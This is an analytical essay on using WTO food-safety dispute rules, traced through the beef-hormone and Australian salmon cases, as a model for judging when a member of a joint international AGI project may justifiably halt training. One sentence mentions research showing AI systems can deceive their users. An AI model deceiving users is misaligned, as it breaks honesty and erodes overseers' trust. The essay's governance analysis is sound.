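# WTO food-safety risk-assessment rules as a model for justifying halts in a shared AI project

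## Halting a shared AI project, and what the WTO food-safety rules require

The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, is a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty that took effect on 1 January 1995. It governs the trade restrictions that states impose to protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. A WTO member may be as strict as it likes, but it must support each restriction with science, and other members can challenge a restriction before a tribunal if they think it lacks that support. Since the late 1990s, these tribunals have built up a body of rulings on how to tell a health measure from protectionism.

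Governments that developed advanced AI together would face a similar problem. Suppose one member, or a minority of members, imposes a halt on training or other development work and gives safety as the reason. The others then need a way to judge whether the danger is real or whether those members want time to catch up. The SPS Agreement could serve as a model, though it would not itself apply to such a halt because it covers pests, diseases and harmful substances in food. Its drafters wanted states to keep the right to protect themselves without being able to use it as a pretext.

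### A joint project with kill switches

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill from the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually concrete design for a joint AI project. MacAskill uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The note is work in progress, and he expects many of its specifics to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

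Nine states would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies would get none. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which depends on their not training frontier models without the project's permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the body of the note, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for founders' agreement, so under it the US could in principle override all eight other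 founders if enough other countries voted with it.

The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including the choice of company to do the work, limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, the date of deployment and the enforcement of the treaty. Stopping a training run is not on the list, so it would presumably count as an ordinary decision, and the other founders could not stop a run by vote if the US wanted to continue. The draft also requires AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", the usual name for a document that ties further development to the results of safety tests. Two-thirds of the votes must approve this policy. It could include rules for stopping a run, but the draft does not provide any.

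The project's data centres would be in several founding countries, with half of them in the US, and the leaders of every founding state, including the smaller ones, would have access to kill switches for them. Forethought says the switches are meant to guard against "defection by the US", for example an American seizure of the data centres once AGI exists. So MacAskill designed them as a remedy for a broken agreement, but nothing in the mechanism would prevent a government from using one because of a safety or commercial concern.

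The draft treaty does not mention the switches, so it has no rule on when a member may use one, what evidence the member must show, how long the stop lasts or who may order a restart. MacAskill also does not say whether one government could act alone, although a switch that needed American consent would be useless for its stated purpose. He doubts the US would accept the arrangement. Forethought offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and may destroy its own share if it thinks others are breaking the terms. This limits the damage one state can do to the project, but it makes the halt partly irreversible, and a state still needs only its own belief to act.

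A flat ban on halts would not solve the problem, because the ability to pause is one of the main reasons for having the project. MacAskill argues that a monopoly on AGI development would give the developer breathing space, and that being able to pause even for a few months at a time could be very valuable. The draft treaty's preamble commits the project to AI that its staff have tested extensively for loss of control and that cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a new bioweapon. If test results suggested that an AI did not meet these standards, a member could cite the preamble as a reason to stop work.

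The same member could have other reasons for a halt. Under the draft, members may train large models outside the project only with the project's approval and oversight, so a state whose companies lag behind the project's chosen contractor gains from any delay. A state that had begun to prepare its own programme would gain more. Others might want leverage. MacAskill lists threats that governments could use to bring the US into the project, including refusing to supply chips and creating a rival "Airbus for AGI", and a government that had made such threats might well use a switch to renegotiate its share. A minister may also sincerely doubt that a model is safe while being glad that six months' delay will help the domestic industry, and may not know which consideration weighed more. A rule that depended on finding the true motive would work badly in such a case. The SPS Agreement mostly avoids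 the question of motive and focuses on the evidence behind a measure and on how the same state treats similar risks elsewhere.

### Why states made the SPS Agreement

Trade rules covered food and health measures long before 1995. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints a plain-language introduction from May 1998 in which the WTO Secretariat described this history. From 1948, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) obliged states to treat imports from different countries alike and treat them no worse than domestic goods. An exception, Article XX(b), allowed measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A state could use it only if the measure did not discriminate unjustifiably and was not a disguised restriction on trade. The exception did not mention scientific evidence.

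During the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, governments were lowering their other trade barriers, and many feared that some would use health rules to make up for lost protection. The Secretariat's introduction explains that a health restriction with no real health purpose can be very effective at keeping out competitors, and that its technical complexity makes it "a particularly deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge". The same could be true of a halt that cites test results only a few specialists can interpret.

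Throughout the treaty, the negotiators separated a state's choice of how much risk to accept from its duty to justify the measures it takes. Each state chooses its own appropriate level of protection, which Annex A(5) defines as the level the state itself deems appropriate, and which many governments call the acceptable level of risk. That level may be zero risk, and no tribunal can tell a state that it ought to tolerate more. However, the state must justify how it gets from the science to the measure. This division is probably the model's most attractive feature for a joint AI project, since the members will never agree on how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and, under rules of this type, they would not have to.

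### The questions a tribunal asks

Under the bargain Victor describes in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, states have wide latitude to depart from international standards if they assess the risk scientifically and do not discriminate. A training module from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, separates states' duties into risk assessment, which means finding out how large a risk is, and risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. The treaty's articles, reprinted in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, are easiest to follow as a series of questions about one measure, although the text does not arrange them as a procedure. The invented example used here is a country that bans imported potatoes to keep out a bacterial rot present in the exporting country.

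A tribunal first asks whether the ban is an SPS measure, which under Annex A(1) depends on its purpose. The ban qualifies because it aims to protect plants "within the territory of the Member" from the spread of a disease. Its form hardly matters, since the definition covers laws, decrees, tests, quarantine and approval procedures. The territorial limit is one difference from an AI halt, in which a state would be stopping work that may take place in other countries, to prevent a danger that would not be confined to any one country.

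If the ban conforms to an international standard set by the recognised body for plant health, it is presumed lawful under Article 3.2. Similar bodies set standards for animal health and food. Article 3.3 allows a country to choose more protection than the standard gives, but the country then needs its own scientific case.

That case has to satisfy two provisions. Article 2.2 allows a measure "only to the extent necessary" to protect life or health, and says a state may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Because of the word "maintain", a ban that was sound when adopted can become unlawful as knowledge improves. Article 5.1 more specifically requires measures to rest on "an assessment, as appropriate to the circumstances, of the risks". Tribunals read the two together and look for a rational or objective relationship between the measure and the science. A state can therefore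 lose if it has scientific papers but no assessment of the risk in question.

Annex A(4) defines risk assessment in two ways, depending on the danger. For pests and diseases, the state must evaluate "the likelihood of entry, establishment or spread" within its territory, together with the biological and economic consequences, "according to the sanitary or phytosanitary measures which might be applied". The potato-importing country would have to estimate how likely the rot is to arrive and take hold, how much damage it would do, and how those estimates would change under a ban, border inspection or a rule that admits only potatoes from disease-free areas. For animal and plant risks, Article 5.3 also lists economic factors to consider, including lost production, the cost of eradication and the relative cost-effectiveness of the alternatives.

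The definition for food is shorter. It covers additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink and animal feed, and requires an evaluation of "the potential for adverse effects on human or animal health". A country limiting a pesticide residue in tea would have to show that the residue can harm people who drink the tea. It would not have to estimate the likelihood of harm in the way the pest definition requires, or compare possible measures within the assessment. "Potential" is easier to establish than "likelihood", and the choice between them would matter a great deal in a halt clause, because tests may show that a model could cause serious harm when nobody can say how probable that harm is.

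When the science does not allow an assessment of either kind, Article 5.7 permits a provisional measure. If "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", a state may act "on the basis of available pertinent information", including information from international bodies and from measures that other states apply. It must also look for the evidence it lacks and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In disputes over Japan's fruit quarantine, tribunals drew four conditions from this text. Evidence is insufficient when it does not permit an adequate risk assessment. Scientific uncertainty alone does not meet this test, because scientists can be uncertain about a danger and still have enough data to assess it. In that case Article 5.7 does not apply, and the state has to meet Article 5.1. Article 5.7 is the provision that matters most for AI, since a government that halts a training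 run may well be acting on a handful of alarming results.

If the potato ban survives this far, it must still satisfy Article 5.5, which covers how the same country handles comparable risks. The country must "avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions in the levels it considers to be appropriate" if those distinctions lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. If it lets in tomatoes that carry the same rot, or does nothing about the rot in its own fields, a tribunal will want to know why potatoes are different. This is the closest the treaty comes to a test for pretext. A state that halted a joint AI project over a capability it tolerated in its own laboratories would face the same question.

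Under Article 5.6, a measure may not be "more trade-restrictive than required" to achieve the chosen level of protection. A footnote adds that the complaining state must identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection and is significantly less restrictive to trade. Testing each shipment of potatoes might be such an alternative to a ban if the tests are reliable enough. If they miss one infected shipment in twenty and the importing country has chosen zero risk, testing doesn't achieve that level of protection and the ban stands. For a joint project, the obvious alternatives to a halt would be further tests, tighter security or a pause in deployment while training continues. Whether any of them was good enough would depend on how much risk the halting state had chosen to accept.

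Article 2.3 prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between members where "identical or similar conditions prevail". It also prohibits disguised restrictions on trade. The complaining state needs to win on only one of these points. Article 5.7 exempts provisional measures only from the requirement of sufficient scientific evidence, so they must still be consistent, non-discriminatory and no more restrictive than required.

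The treaty also requires openness, whether or not anyone brings a dispute. Under Annex B, a state must normally notify other members of a new regulation while it can still be changed, and take their comments into account. In an urgent case, it may act first if it notifies them immediately and describes the problem. Article 5.8 entitles a state whose exports suffer to an explanation. States need not disclose confidential information whose release would harm "the legitimate commercial interests of particular enterprises". AI developers would certainly invoke a similar exception, and so might a government whose evidence of danger came from a secret evaluation.

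### How a dispute runs

The WTO's *A unique contribution*, an introduction for the general public, describes disputes as "essentially about broken promises". Members have agreed to bring their complaints to the common procedure and not to retaliate on their own judgement. Any member may complain without showing that it has lost trade. In the long-running dispute over bananas, the United States challenged European import rules although it was not exporting bananas to Europe.

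The complaining state, or complainant, first asks for consultations with the state that took the measure, the respondent. If talks do not settle the matter within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally of three people, which the respondent cannot block indefinitely. Most disputes end before that stage. *A unique contribution*, in a version with figures to July 2005, reports that about 130 of 332 cases had gone through to a full panel.

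The panel receives written arguments, holds hearings and writes a report, generally within six months. Panellists are usually trade officials or lawyers who can rarely judge a dispute between toxicologists, so under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement a panel should seek advice on scientific matters from outside experts, whom it chooses after consulting both sides. The experts answer the panel's questions but do not decide the case. This arrangement matters for AI because most people able to evaluate a frontier model have worked for, or taken money from, a company that builds them, and both sides would have grounds to object to almost any expert.

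The book chapter *Evidence and Proof* explains that the WTO follows the ordinary rule that whoever asserts something must prove it. The complainant therefore has to make an initial case that the measure breaks the treaty before the respondent has to answer it. In a shared AI project, this rule would favour the member that halted the work, because the members who wanted to resume would first have to show that its evidence was inadequate. This could be hard if that member held the evidence, so it would have to explain the halt before any dispute began.

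Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, though it has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A report takes effect once the full membership adopts it, which happens almost automatically unless every member present opposes it. A losing respondent must then bring the measure into line. The measure stays in force until then because WTO panels do not issue interim orders. A ban on potatoes costs the exporter some sales in the meantime, but in a project whose value depends on staying ahead of rivals, a halt that lasted through the consultations and six months of panel work could give a member acting on a pretext everything it wanted, even if it lost the case.

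### Trade law and AI so far

Most of the writing on WTO law and AI concerns ordinary products and services. Liu and Lin (2020) surveyed the subject early in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, using robot lawyers, automated driving, computer-generated works and automated decisions as cases. They expected states to regulate AI differently because their values differ, and urged the WTO to defer to those differences rather than push hard for common rules. That advice suits a shared project poorly, because one member's local judgement would stop everyone's work.

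Much of the later discussion uses a related treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers product regulations and standards other than SPS measures. Governments already treat it as the natural place for AI rules. The European Union notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021, according to a presentation on the committee's work by Locks (2023), and other members have notified rules on drones, automated vehicles and software. *Navigating the AI Frontier in Int Trade Law*, a paper from the World Trade Institute in Bern, examines whether the treaty can govern AI effectively. It lists several difficulties, including the lack of agreed terms, doubt over whether AI fits the treaty's categories, and how to regulate a technology that adapts after its release.

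The TBT Agreement would be a looser model for halts. It allows regulation for a wide range of purposes, including national security, and lists scientific information as one relevant element in assessing a risk. It has no equivalent of Article 5.1, so a state need not base its regulation on a risk assessment, and no equivalent of the duty in Article 5.7 to seek the missing evidence. A member of a joint project that wanted to stop work for strategic reasons could simply cite its security under TBT-style rules, but would find the halt much harder to justify under rules modelled on the SPS Agreement.

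*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* considers whether WTO law could justify sanctions against a member for its controversial uses of AI. Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, applies WTO rules to trade measures that respond to job losses. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026), a broader proposal, treats the WTO's agreements on goods, services and intellectual property as precedents, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

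In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a paper about extinction risk, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm, and they briefly cite Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement as a sign that the principle has spread from environmental law to public health. The principle's legal status is less secure than their argument requires, and they note in footnotes that WTO tribunals in 1998 and 2006 declined to treat it as settled general law. Article 5.7 is also odd support for a duty to act, because it says that a state "may" adopt provisional measures, and most of its text sets out what the state owes the others if it does. Druzin and colleagues ask whether governments must restrain AI, whereas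 the members of a joint project would need to know whether a government that had already stopped the work was entitled to do so. No published proposal appears to have used the SPS rules to answer that question.

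## The beef hormone ban: a measure that failed for want of a specific risk assessment

*European Communities restrictions on imports of beef treated with hormones*, a case note, describes the first dispute under the SPS Agreement, which was also part of a long trade battle between the United States and Europe. North American farmers gave cattle hormones to make them grow faster, and the European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then called in the WTO, banned imports of the meat. The Appellate Body sided with the EC on most questions of principle and rejected the charge that the ban was disguised protectionism. It still found the ban unlawful because the EC had no assessment of the specific risk it cited.

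### The ban and the complaints

The EC introduced the ban in stages. A directive of July 1981 prohibited farmers from giving animals substances with a hormonal action and banned the sale of domestic or imported meat from treated animals. It left five hormones to the laws of the member states until officials could examine their effects. Three of these occur naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and two are synthetic (trenbolone acetate and zeranol). A sixth hormone, the synthetic melengestrol acetate (MGA), fell under the general prohibition from the start. In 1988 the EC banned the other five as growth promoters too, and the import ban took effect in 1989. Member states could still let vets give animals the natural hormones for treatment or breeding, under strict conditions.

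All this happened before the SPS Agreement existed, and the EC argued that the treaty's main duties covered only measures enacted after 1 January 1995. The tribunals disagreed, because the treaty contains no exemption for older measures that remain in force. The EC therefore had to justify its 1980s ban under a requirement that did not exist when it adopted the ban.

The United States and Canada held consultations with the EC in March 1996 and then brought separate complaints, which were heard by panels with the same three members. In August 1997 the panels found three violations. The EC had no risk assessment to support the ban (Article 5.1), its levels of protection were inconsistent in a way that resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade (Article 5.5), and it had departed from international standards without justification (Article 3.1). All three parties appealed.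 The WTO Appellate Body's report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (16 January 1998), upheld the first finding and reversed the other two. The European Commission welcomed the outcome the same day.

The Appellate Body also reversed the panel's ruling that the state imposing a measure must prove it lawful, although it found that the complainants had made their initial case. It rejected the EC's argument that the panel should defer to any reasonable judgement by the EC's authorities. The panel's task, it said, was an "objective assessment of the facts", which requires more than accepting the government's conclusions but less than redoing its investigation. The Appellate Body explained this standard more fully in its second hormone ruling, in 2008.

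### What can count as a risk assessment

The panel had described risk assessment as identifying the harmful effects and then evaluating the "potential or probability" that they will occur. The Appellate Body accepted these two steps but objected to the word "probability", because the treaty's definition for food uses only the word "potential", and "probability" implies that the risk must reach some threshold. The panel had also dismissed an estimated risk of between zero and one in a million because it was not "scientifically identified". The Appellate Body replied that if the panel meant a risk must reach a certain size before a state may act on it, nothing in the treaty supports that. A risk assessment need not produce a number, and a state that wants no added risk may act on a very small risk.

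However, a state cannot justify a ban merely because scientists can never be absolutely certain that a substance will not harm anyone. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this theoretical uncertainty is not the kind of risk that Article 5.1 requires a state to assess. Otherwise a government could ban any product it liked, and the duty to assess risks would be meaningless. Under this rule, a member of a joint AI project could not justify a halt by observing that nobody can prove a model safe. It would need to identify a harm the model might cause and produce some evidence that the harm is possible.

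The next disagreement was about misuse. Most of the studies before the panel had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice (the approved doses and waiting periods). The EC worried that some farmers would not follow it and that inspectors would fail to catch them. The panel thought such problems belonged to risk management and excluded them from the assessment as "non-scientific". The Appellate Body pointed out that the term "risk management" does not appear in the treaty. Article 5.2 tells states to take account of production methods, inspection and testing, many of which nobody can study in a laboratory. An assessment may therefore cover the danger "in the real world where people live and work and die". An equivalent assessment of an AI system would count the chance that someone steals the model or that staff ignore the safety procedures, as well as what the model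 does in a controlled test.

The Appellate Body was also fairly generous about scientific disagreement. The panel had found that the scientific conclusion implied by the ban did not match the conclusions of the studies. The Appellate Body considered this comparison useful but not decisive. It held that the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant", or reasonably support, the measure, which is the source of the requirement that the two be rationally related. An assessment may include a minority view alongside the mainstream one. Governments usually follow the mainstream, but a responsible government may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The Appellate Body thought this especially true where the danger is life-threatening and appears clear and imminent. For many warnings about advanced AI, it would probably be easier to show that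 the danger is life-threatening than that it appears clear and imminent.

The panel had also required evidence that EC institutions took the studies into account when they adopted the ban or later. The Appellate Body found no basis for this requirement in the text. "Based on" refers to an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, which a tribunal can observe whatever officials had in mind. A state may also use an assessment carried out by another state or an international organisation. These rules would help a small member of an AI project that has no testing laboratory, but also a member that stopped the work for commercial reasons and found a scientific justification afterwards.

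### Precaution inside the treaty

The EC's broadest argument was that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and had no such status. Canada considered it an emerging principle that might become law in future. The Appellate Body declined to decide, calling it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to take a position on such an abstract question.

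The Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle cannot override Articles 5.1 and 5.2 of the SPS Agreement, because the treaty does not list precaution as an excuse for a measure that breaks its other provisions. The treaty does reflect precaution in Article 5.7, on provisional measures, and in each state's right to choose more protection than international standards give. The Appellate Body added that a panel judging whether there is enough evidence should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act prudently where the damage could be irreversible, such as loss of life. It is hard to say how much weight this instruction carries, since the ban failed even though the dispute concerned cancer.

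The EC had expressly chosen not to rely on Article 5.7. Invoking it would have required the EC to present a ban already several years old as provisional and to accept the article's duties. The EC did not rely on the article until it adopted a new directive in 2003.

### Why the ban still failed

The EC submitted substantial scientific material. This included a 1982 report by the EC's own scientific committees, known as the Lamming Report, and 1988 and 1989 reports by JECFA, the expert committee on food additives run jointly by two United Nations agencies. The EC also submitted 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), papers from a conference it held in 1995, and articles and opinions by individual scientists.

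The Lamming and JECFA reports seemed to the panel to meet the minimum requirements of a risk assessment, but they contradicted the EC's ban by concluding that the hormones were safe as growth promoters when farmers used them properly. The IARC monographs and the individual opinions were more alarming, and the Appellate Body accepted that they "do indeed show the existence of a general risk of cancer". But they dealt with whole categories of hormones, or with the hormones in general. None evaluated the danger from residues left in meat after farmers had used the hormones to fatten cattle, as the treaty's definition requires when it refers to effects "arising from the presence" of a substance in food. The Appellate Body called this material relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand", so it could not support the ban.

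Evidence that a hormone can cause cancer does not establish whether the small extra amount in treated meat matters. People already consume these hormones in other foods, and the panel noted that some natural foods, such as eggs and broccoli, contain more natural hormone than farmers' treatments leave in meat. The effect of the added amount therefore has to be studied. According to the panel's experts, JECFA had already taken the IARC data into account when it reached its reassuring conclusion.

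One scientist did estimate the specific risk. Dr Lucier, an expert advising the panel, told a meeting in February 1997 that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. He attributed perhaps several thousand of these cases to oestrogens from all outside sources, including food, and one to eating meat containing oestrogens that farmers had used, as prescribed, to promote growth. The panel thought he was referring to all the oestrogen in treated meat, but he meant only the small fraction that farmers add. The Appellate Body corrected this mistake and calculated in a footnote that his estimate could mean up to 371 cancers among the EU's 371 million people. That figure is probably too high, because the footnote applied a rate for women to the whole population, but even half as many cancers would be serious.

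The Appellate Body objected to the basis of Lucier's one-in-a-million estimate, not its size. He did not claim to have derived it from studies, by himself or under his supervision, that focused on hormone residues in meat. A single divergent opinion of this sort was "not reasonably sufficient" to overturn the studies that had examined residues and found them safe. This considerably narrows the ruling that governments may follow dissenting scientists, because those scientists must have investigated the particular issue. An eminent AI researcher's personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe would face the same objection.

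The panel had almost no evidence on MGA. The EC argued that because MGA mimics progesterone, the IARC's work on that family of hormones was highly relevant. The Appellate Body found no study showing how closely MGA resembles the other hormones, or what its residues do to people who eat them. The United States and Canada had approved the drug on the basis of their own assessments, but they declined to submit these because the material was proprietary and confidential. The panel did not ask for them, and the Appellate Body held that the panel had no duty to gather the data. The EC therefore lost on MGA. If a joint AI project copied this rule, the member or contractor that ran the most important tests could defeat a halt by withholding the results.

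The EC had won the right to count risks from misuse of the hormones, but this did not help it in the end either, because it had never properly assessed them. A European Parliament inquiry into meat quality had led to a report in 1989, but the EC submitted none of the original studies and evidence to the panel. A workshop at the 1995 conference had examined detection and control, but only one of its papers dealt with the problem systematically, and that paper set out a theoretical framework without investigating what happened on farms or at borders. The Appellate Body thought the paper might at best be the beginning of an assessment.

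The demand for specific evidence would be harder to meet for a halt on AI training than for a ban on beef. Scientists can measure residues in existing meat, but a government that wants to stop a training run is worried about an unfinished model, so its best evidence may come from an earlier one. The treatment of MGA suggests that a tribunal would want proof that the two models are alike in relevant ways. Like the IARC monographs, general papers showing that AI systems can deceive their users would not be enough by themselves.

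### The reversed finding of protectionism

The panel had also concluded that the ban amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Its reasoning began with two antimicrobial drugs, carbadox and olaquindox, which European farmers could mix into feed to make piglets grow. Experts confirmed to the panel that carbadox damages genes, and JECFA had classed it as a cause of cancer. Yet the EC set no limit on residues of these drugs in pork, while it tolerated no residues of growth hormones in beef. The EC replied, among other things, that carbadox works only in young piglets and leaves practically no residue, but neither tribunal accepted that this justified the difference.

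The panel then inferred that the EC had banned growth promoters in beef but allowed them in pork to favour its own producers. The difference in treatment was, in its view, suspiciously large, and the EC had given no plausible reason for it. Official documents from the time mentioned other aims besides health, including higher beef consumption, smaller beef surpluses and better treatment for domestic producers. Before the ban, European farmers had used the hormones on a much smaller share of their animals than American and Canadian farmers, so the ban mainly affected imports. The EC also seemed to want to limit its beef surplus, whereas it had no surplus of pork and cared more about competing abroad in that market.

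The suspicion of protectionism was plausible, but the Appellate Body did not think the evidence supported it. An unjustifiable difference in levels of protection can be a "warning" signal, but a tribunal must still show that the measure itself discriminates or is a disguised restriction on trade. The ban also applied to European farmers, who could not use the hormones and so could not export treated meat. The record contained ample evidence of intense public concern, including about the cancer studies and scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs. Some of the ban's economic aims also had innocent explanations. Four or five member states had allowed certain hormones while the rest prohibited them, and the EC needed common rules for beef to move freely between them. Higher beef consumption would also benefit foreign farmers who did not use hormones. The Appellate Body declined to infer that the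 ban was "not really designed" to protect people from cancer, and it reversed the panel's finding.

The ban therefore lost on its evidence, though nobody had shown it to be protectionist. This makes the SPS rules a poor way to detect bad motives. Article 5.1 tests whether the science supports the measure, so a sincere government can easily fail by acting on fear or on research that is too general, and a cynical one can pass if good research happens to support what it already wanted to do. If a joint AI project adopted the same test, a failed justification would be a reason to resume work, but only weak evidence that the halting member had acted in bad faith. Punishing the member for bad faith on that basis would discourage honest warnings, especially early ones, when specific evidence is scarcest.

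The facts that cleared the EC could still help a project judge motive. The EC had imposed the rule on its own farmers, and its citizens' worries were well documented. A member that stops comparable work in its own laboratories, and whose officials raised the danger before any quarrel over contracts or shares, looks more credible than one that does neither. But the same rule can burden some members less than others. European farmers gave up less than North American ones because fewer of them used hormones, and a country with no advanced AI company would give up almost nothing by prohibiting frontier training at home.

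Peel (2004) argues in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement* that WTO tribunals keep treating science as the deciding test, despite the Appellate Body's efforts to leave governments some flexibility. She contrasts this with American and European courts, which broadly defer to regulators when the science is uncertain. She reasons that domestic judges can draw on shared values when they decide which risks are acceptable, whereas WTO tribunals have no comparable reference points and so rely on science even for questions that are partly about values. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends the Appellate Body, crediting it with "a rather sensitive approach" to these disputes. The hormone ruling partly supports both views, since its general principles gave governments considerable discretion but its treatment of the evidence took much of it away. Peel's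 explanation probably applies more strongly to a joint AI project, whose members would agree even less about which risks are worth taking.

### The price of keeping the ban

The EC kept the ban past its compliance deadline of 13 May 1999. Four days later, the United States asked for permission to retaliate by withdrawing tariff concessions on European goods worth US$202 million a year. Raghavan reports in *US beef-hormone damage set at $117 million* that the United States had at first put the damage at about US$900 million. The EC put it at no more than US$53.3 million. The three members of the original panel arbitrated the amount.

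In the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), the decision on the American request, the arbitrators estimated what the United States would export to Europe each year if the EC had lifted the ban on the day of the deadline, and subtracted what it could still export with the ban in place. For high-quality beef, Europe's import quota capped the trade at 11,500 tonnes. The arbitrators assigned the United States 92% of that at US$5,342 a tonne and deducted continuing exports, which left a loss of US$32.7 million. Edible offal such as liver and tongue had no quota and accounted for the larger loss, US$84.1 million. The arbitrators refused to add US$20.1 million for sales that American marketing campaigns might have produced, because they considered it too speculative. The total came to US$116.8 million a year.

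Canada had asked for C$75 million, while the EC estimated about C$3.5 million. The WTO's *European Communities* (1999), a companion decision with the same date and title, allowed C$11.3 million a year, or roughly US$7.7 million at Raghavan's exchange rate. Both countries suspended their concessions at these levels on 26 July 1999, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The United States set duties of 100% on products including beef, pork and canned tomatoes. Farmers Weekly's *WTO approves US beef sanctions* (1999) reported that American officials aimed the duties at France, Germany, Italy and Denmark, which they thought had done most to preserve the ban.

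The arbitrators stressed that retaliation is meant to induce a state to comply, and that it may not exceed the harm or punish the state. They counted only losses after the deadline, so American exporters received nothing for the ten years in which the ban had kept out their beef before then. A member that halted an AI project on a pretext could easily bear such a remedy, because it would face no retaliation for the time it gained before the deadline. Retaliation also did not change the EC's policy on beef. The ban was still in force in April 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2014).

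## Australian salmon and Korean fish: inferring protectionism from inconsistent treatment

In January 1998 the Appellate Body refused to infer that Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef was disguised protectionism. Nine months later it upheld that inference about an Australian ban on salmon, mainly because Australia let in other fish that could carry the same diseases. Japan also relied on comparisons to challenge South Korean restrictions on food from the area around Fukushima, but lost on appeal in 2019.

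In *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation*, Marceau and Trachtman (2014) point out that a protectionist measure can be hard to distinguish from one that restricts trade only incidentally. Both keep out imports, and the government will give the same reason for both. Tribunals therefore look at how the government handles similar dangers.

### The ban on uncooked salmon

Australia had banned imports of uncooked salmon since 1975 to keep out fish diseases, but it admitted heat-treated salmon. Canada wanted to sell fresh, chilled and frozen salmon there. In a draft report of May 1995, Australian officials recommended admitting wild, ocean-caught Pacific salmon if exporters removed the head, gills and guts and met other conditions. Canada requested consultations on 5 October 1995, according to the panel's report, available online as the WTO's *Australia* (2017). In their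 final report of December 1996, the officials reversed their advice, and the Director of Quarantine kept the ban.

The panel ruled for Canada in June 1998, but it had mistakenly examined the heat-treatment rule instead of the ban. The WTO's Appellate Body corrected the mistake in its report on the appeal, *Australia* (1998), and applied the treaty to the ban. It could do so only where the panel had established the necessary facts or the parties agreed on them, because appeals are limited to questions of law. This limit affected the outcome of both the salmon and the Fukushima disputes.

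### Why a possible danger is not enough

The Appellate Body divided the treaty's definition of risk assessment for pests and diseases into three tasks. A state must identify the diseases it wants to keep out and the harm they could do, evaluate how likely they are to arrive and spread, and evaluate that likelihood again under each measure it might take. Australian officials had completed the first task for 24 diseases, but not the other two.

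"Likelihood" here means probability, so a state must do more than conclude that a disease might arrive. The panel had been willing to accept "some" evaluation of likelihood, but the Appellate Body said this was not enough. As in the hormone case, the assessment need not give a number or show that the risk reaches any minimum. The final report evaluated some elements of probability for some of the diseases, but in places it offered only vague statements that harm was possible. One expert told the panel that the 1995 draft was more useful. The draft concluded from the data that the risk was negligible, while acknowledging that the overall risk could not be quantified. The final report gave more weight to what was unknown. The Appellate Body held that unknowns do not excuse a state from evaluating likelihood.

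The officials had also listed five quarantine options, from heat treatment to gutting the fish, without properly assessing how much each would reduce the overall risk. Because Australia had no other risk assessment, the ban broke Article 5.1.

A halt clause with the same definition would require more than a test showing that an AI model can help with a dangerous task. The halting member would have to judge, at least qualitatively, how probable serious harm is if training continues, and how much tighter security or further testing, instead of a halt, would reduce that probability. Comparing measures may be easier, since people can often agree that one precaution is safer than another when they cannot agree how dangerous the situation is.

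### Bait herring and ornamental fish

To prove a breach of Article 5.5, a complainant must show that the respondent has different levels of protection in comparable situations, that the differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that they result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Victor sums up the principle as comparable protection in comparable situations.

The panel compared the salmon ban with the treatment of four groups of fish that Australia admitted, often without controls. Two groups were uncooked fish for people to eat, such as cod, haddock and eel. The others were whole frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish. Australia argued that two situations are comparable only if they involve both the same diseases and the same consequences. The Appellate Body held that either is enough, and that the situations need to share only one disease. Because this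 test requires so little, a state can't escape the comparison by pointing to differences of detail.

The evidence on whether the differences were arbitrary suggested that bait herring and ornamental fish were at least as risky as the salmon, and possibly riskier. This is unsurprising because anglers put bait directly into the water, while most imported salmon is eaten. Yet Australia let in the bait and ornamental fish while describing its level of protection for salmon as "very conservative".

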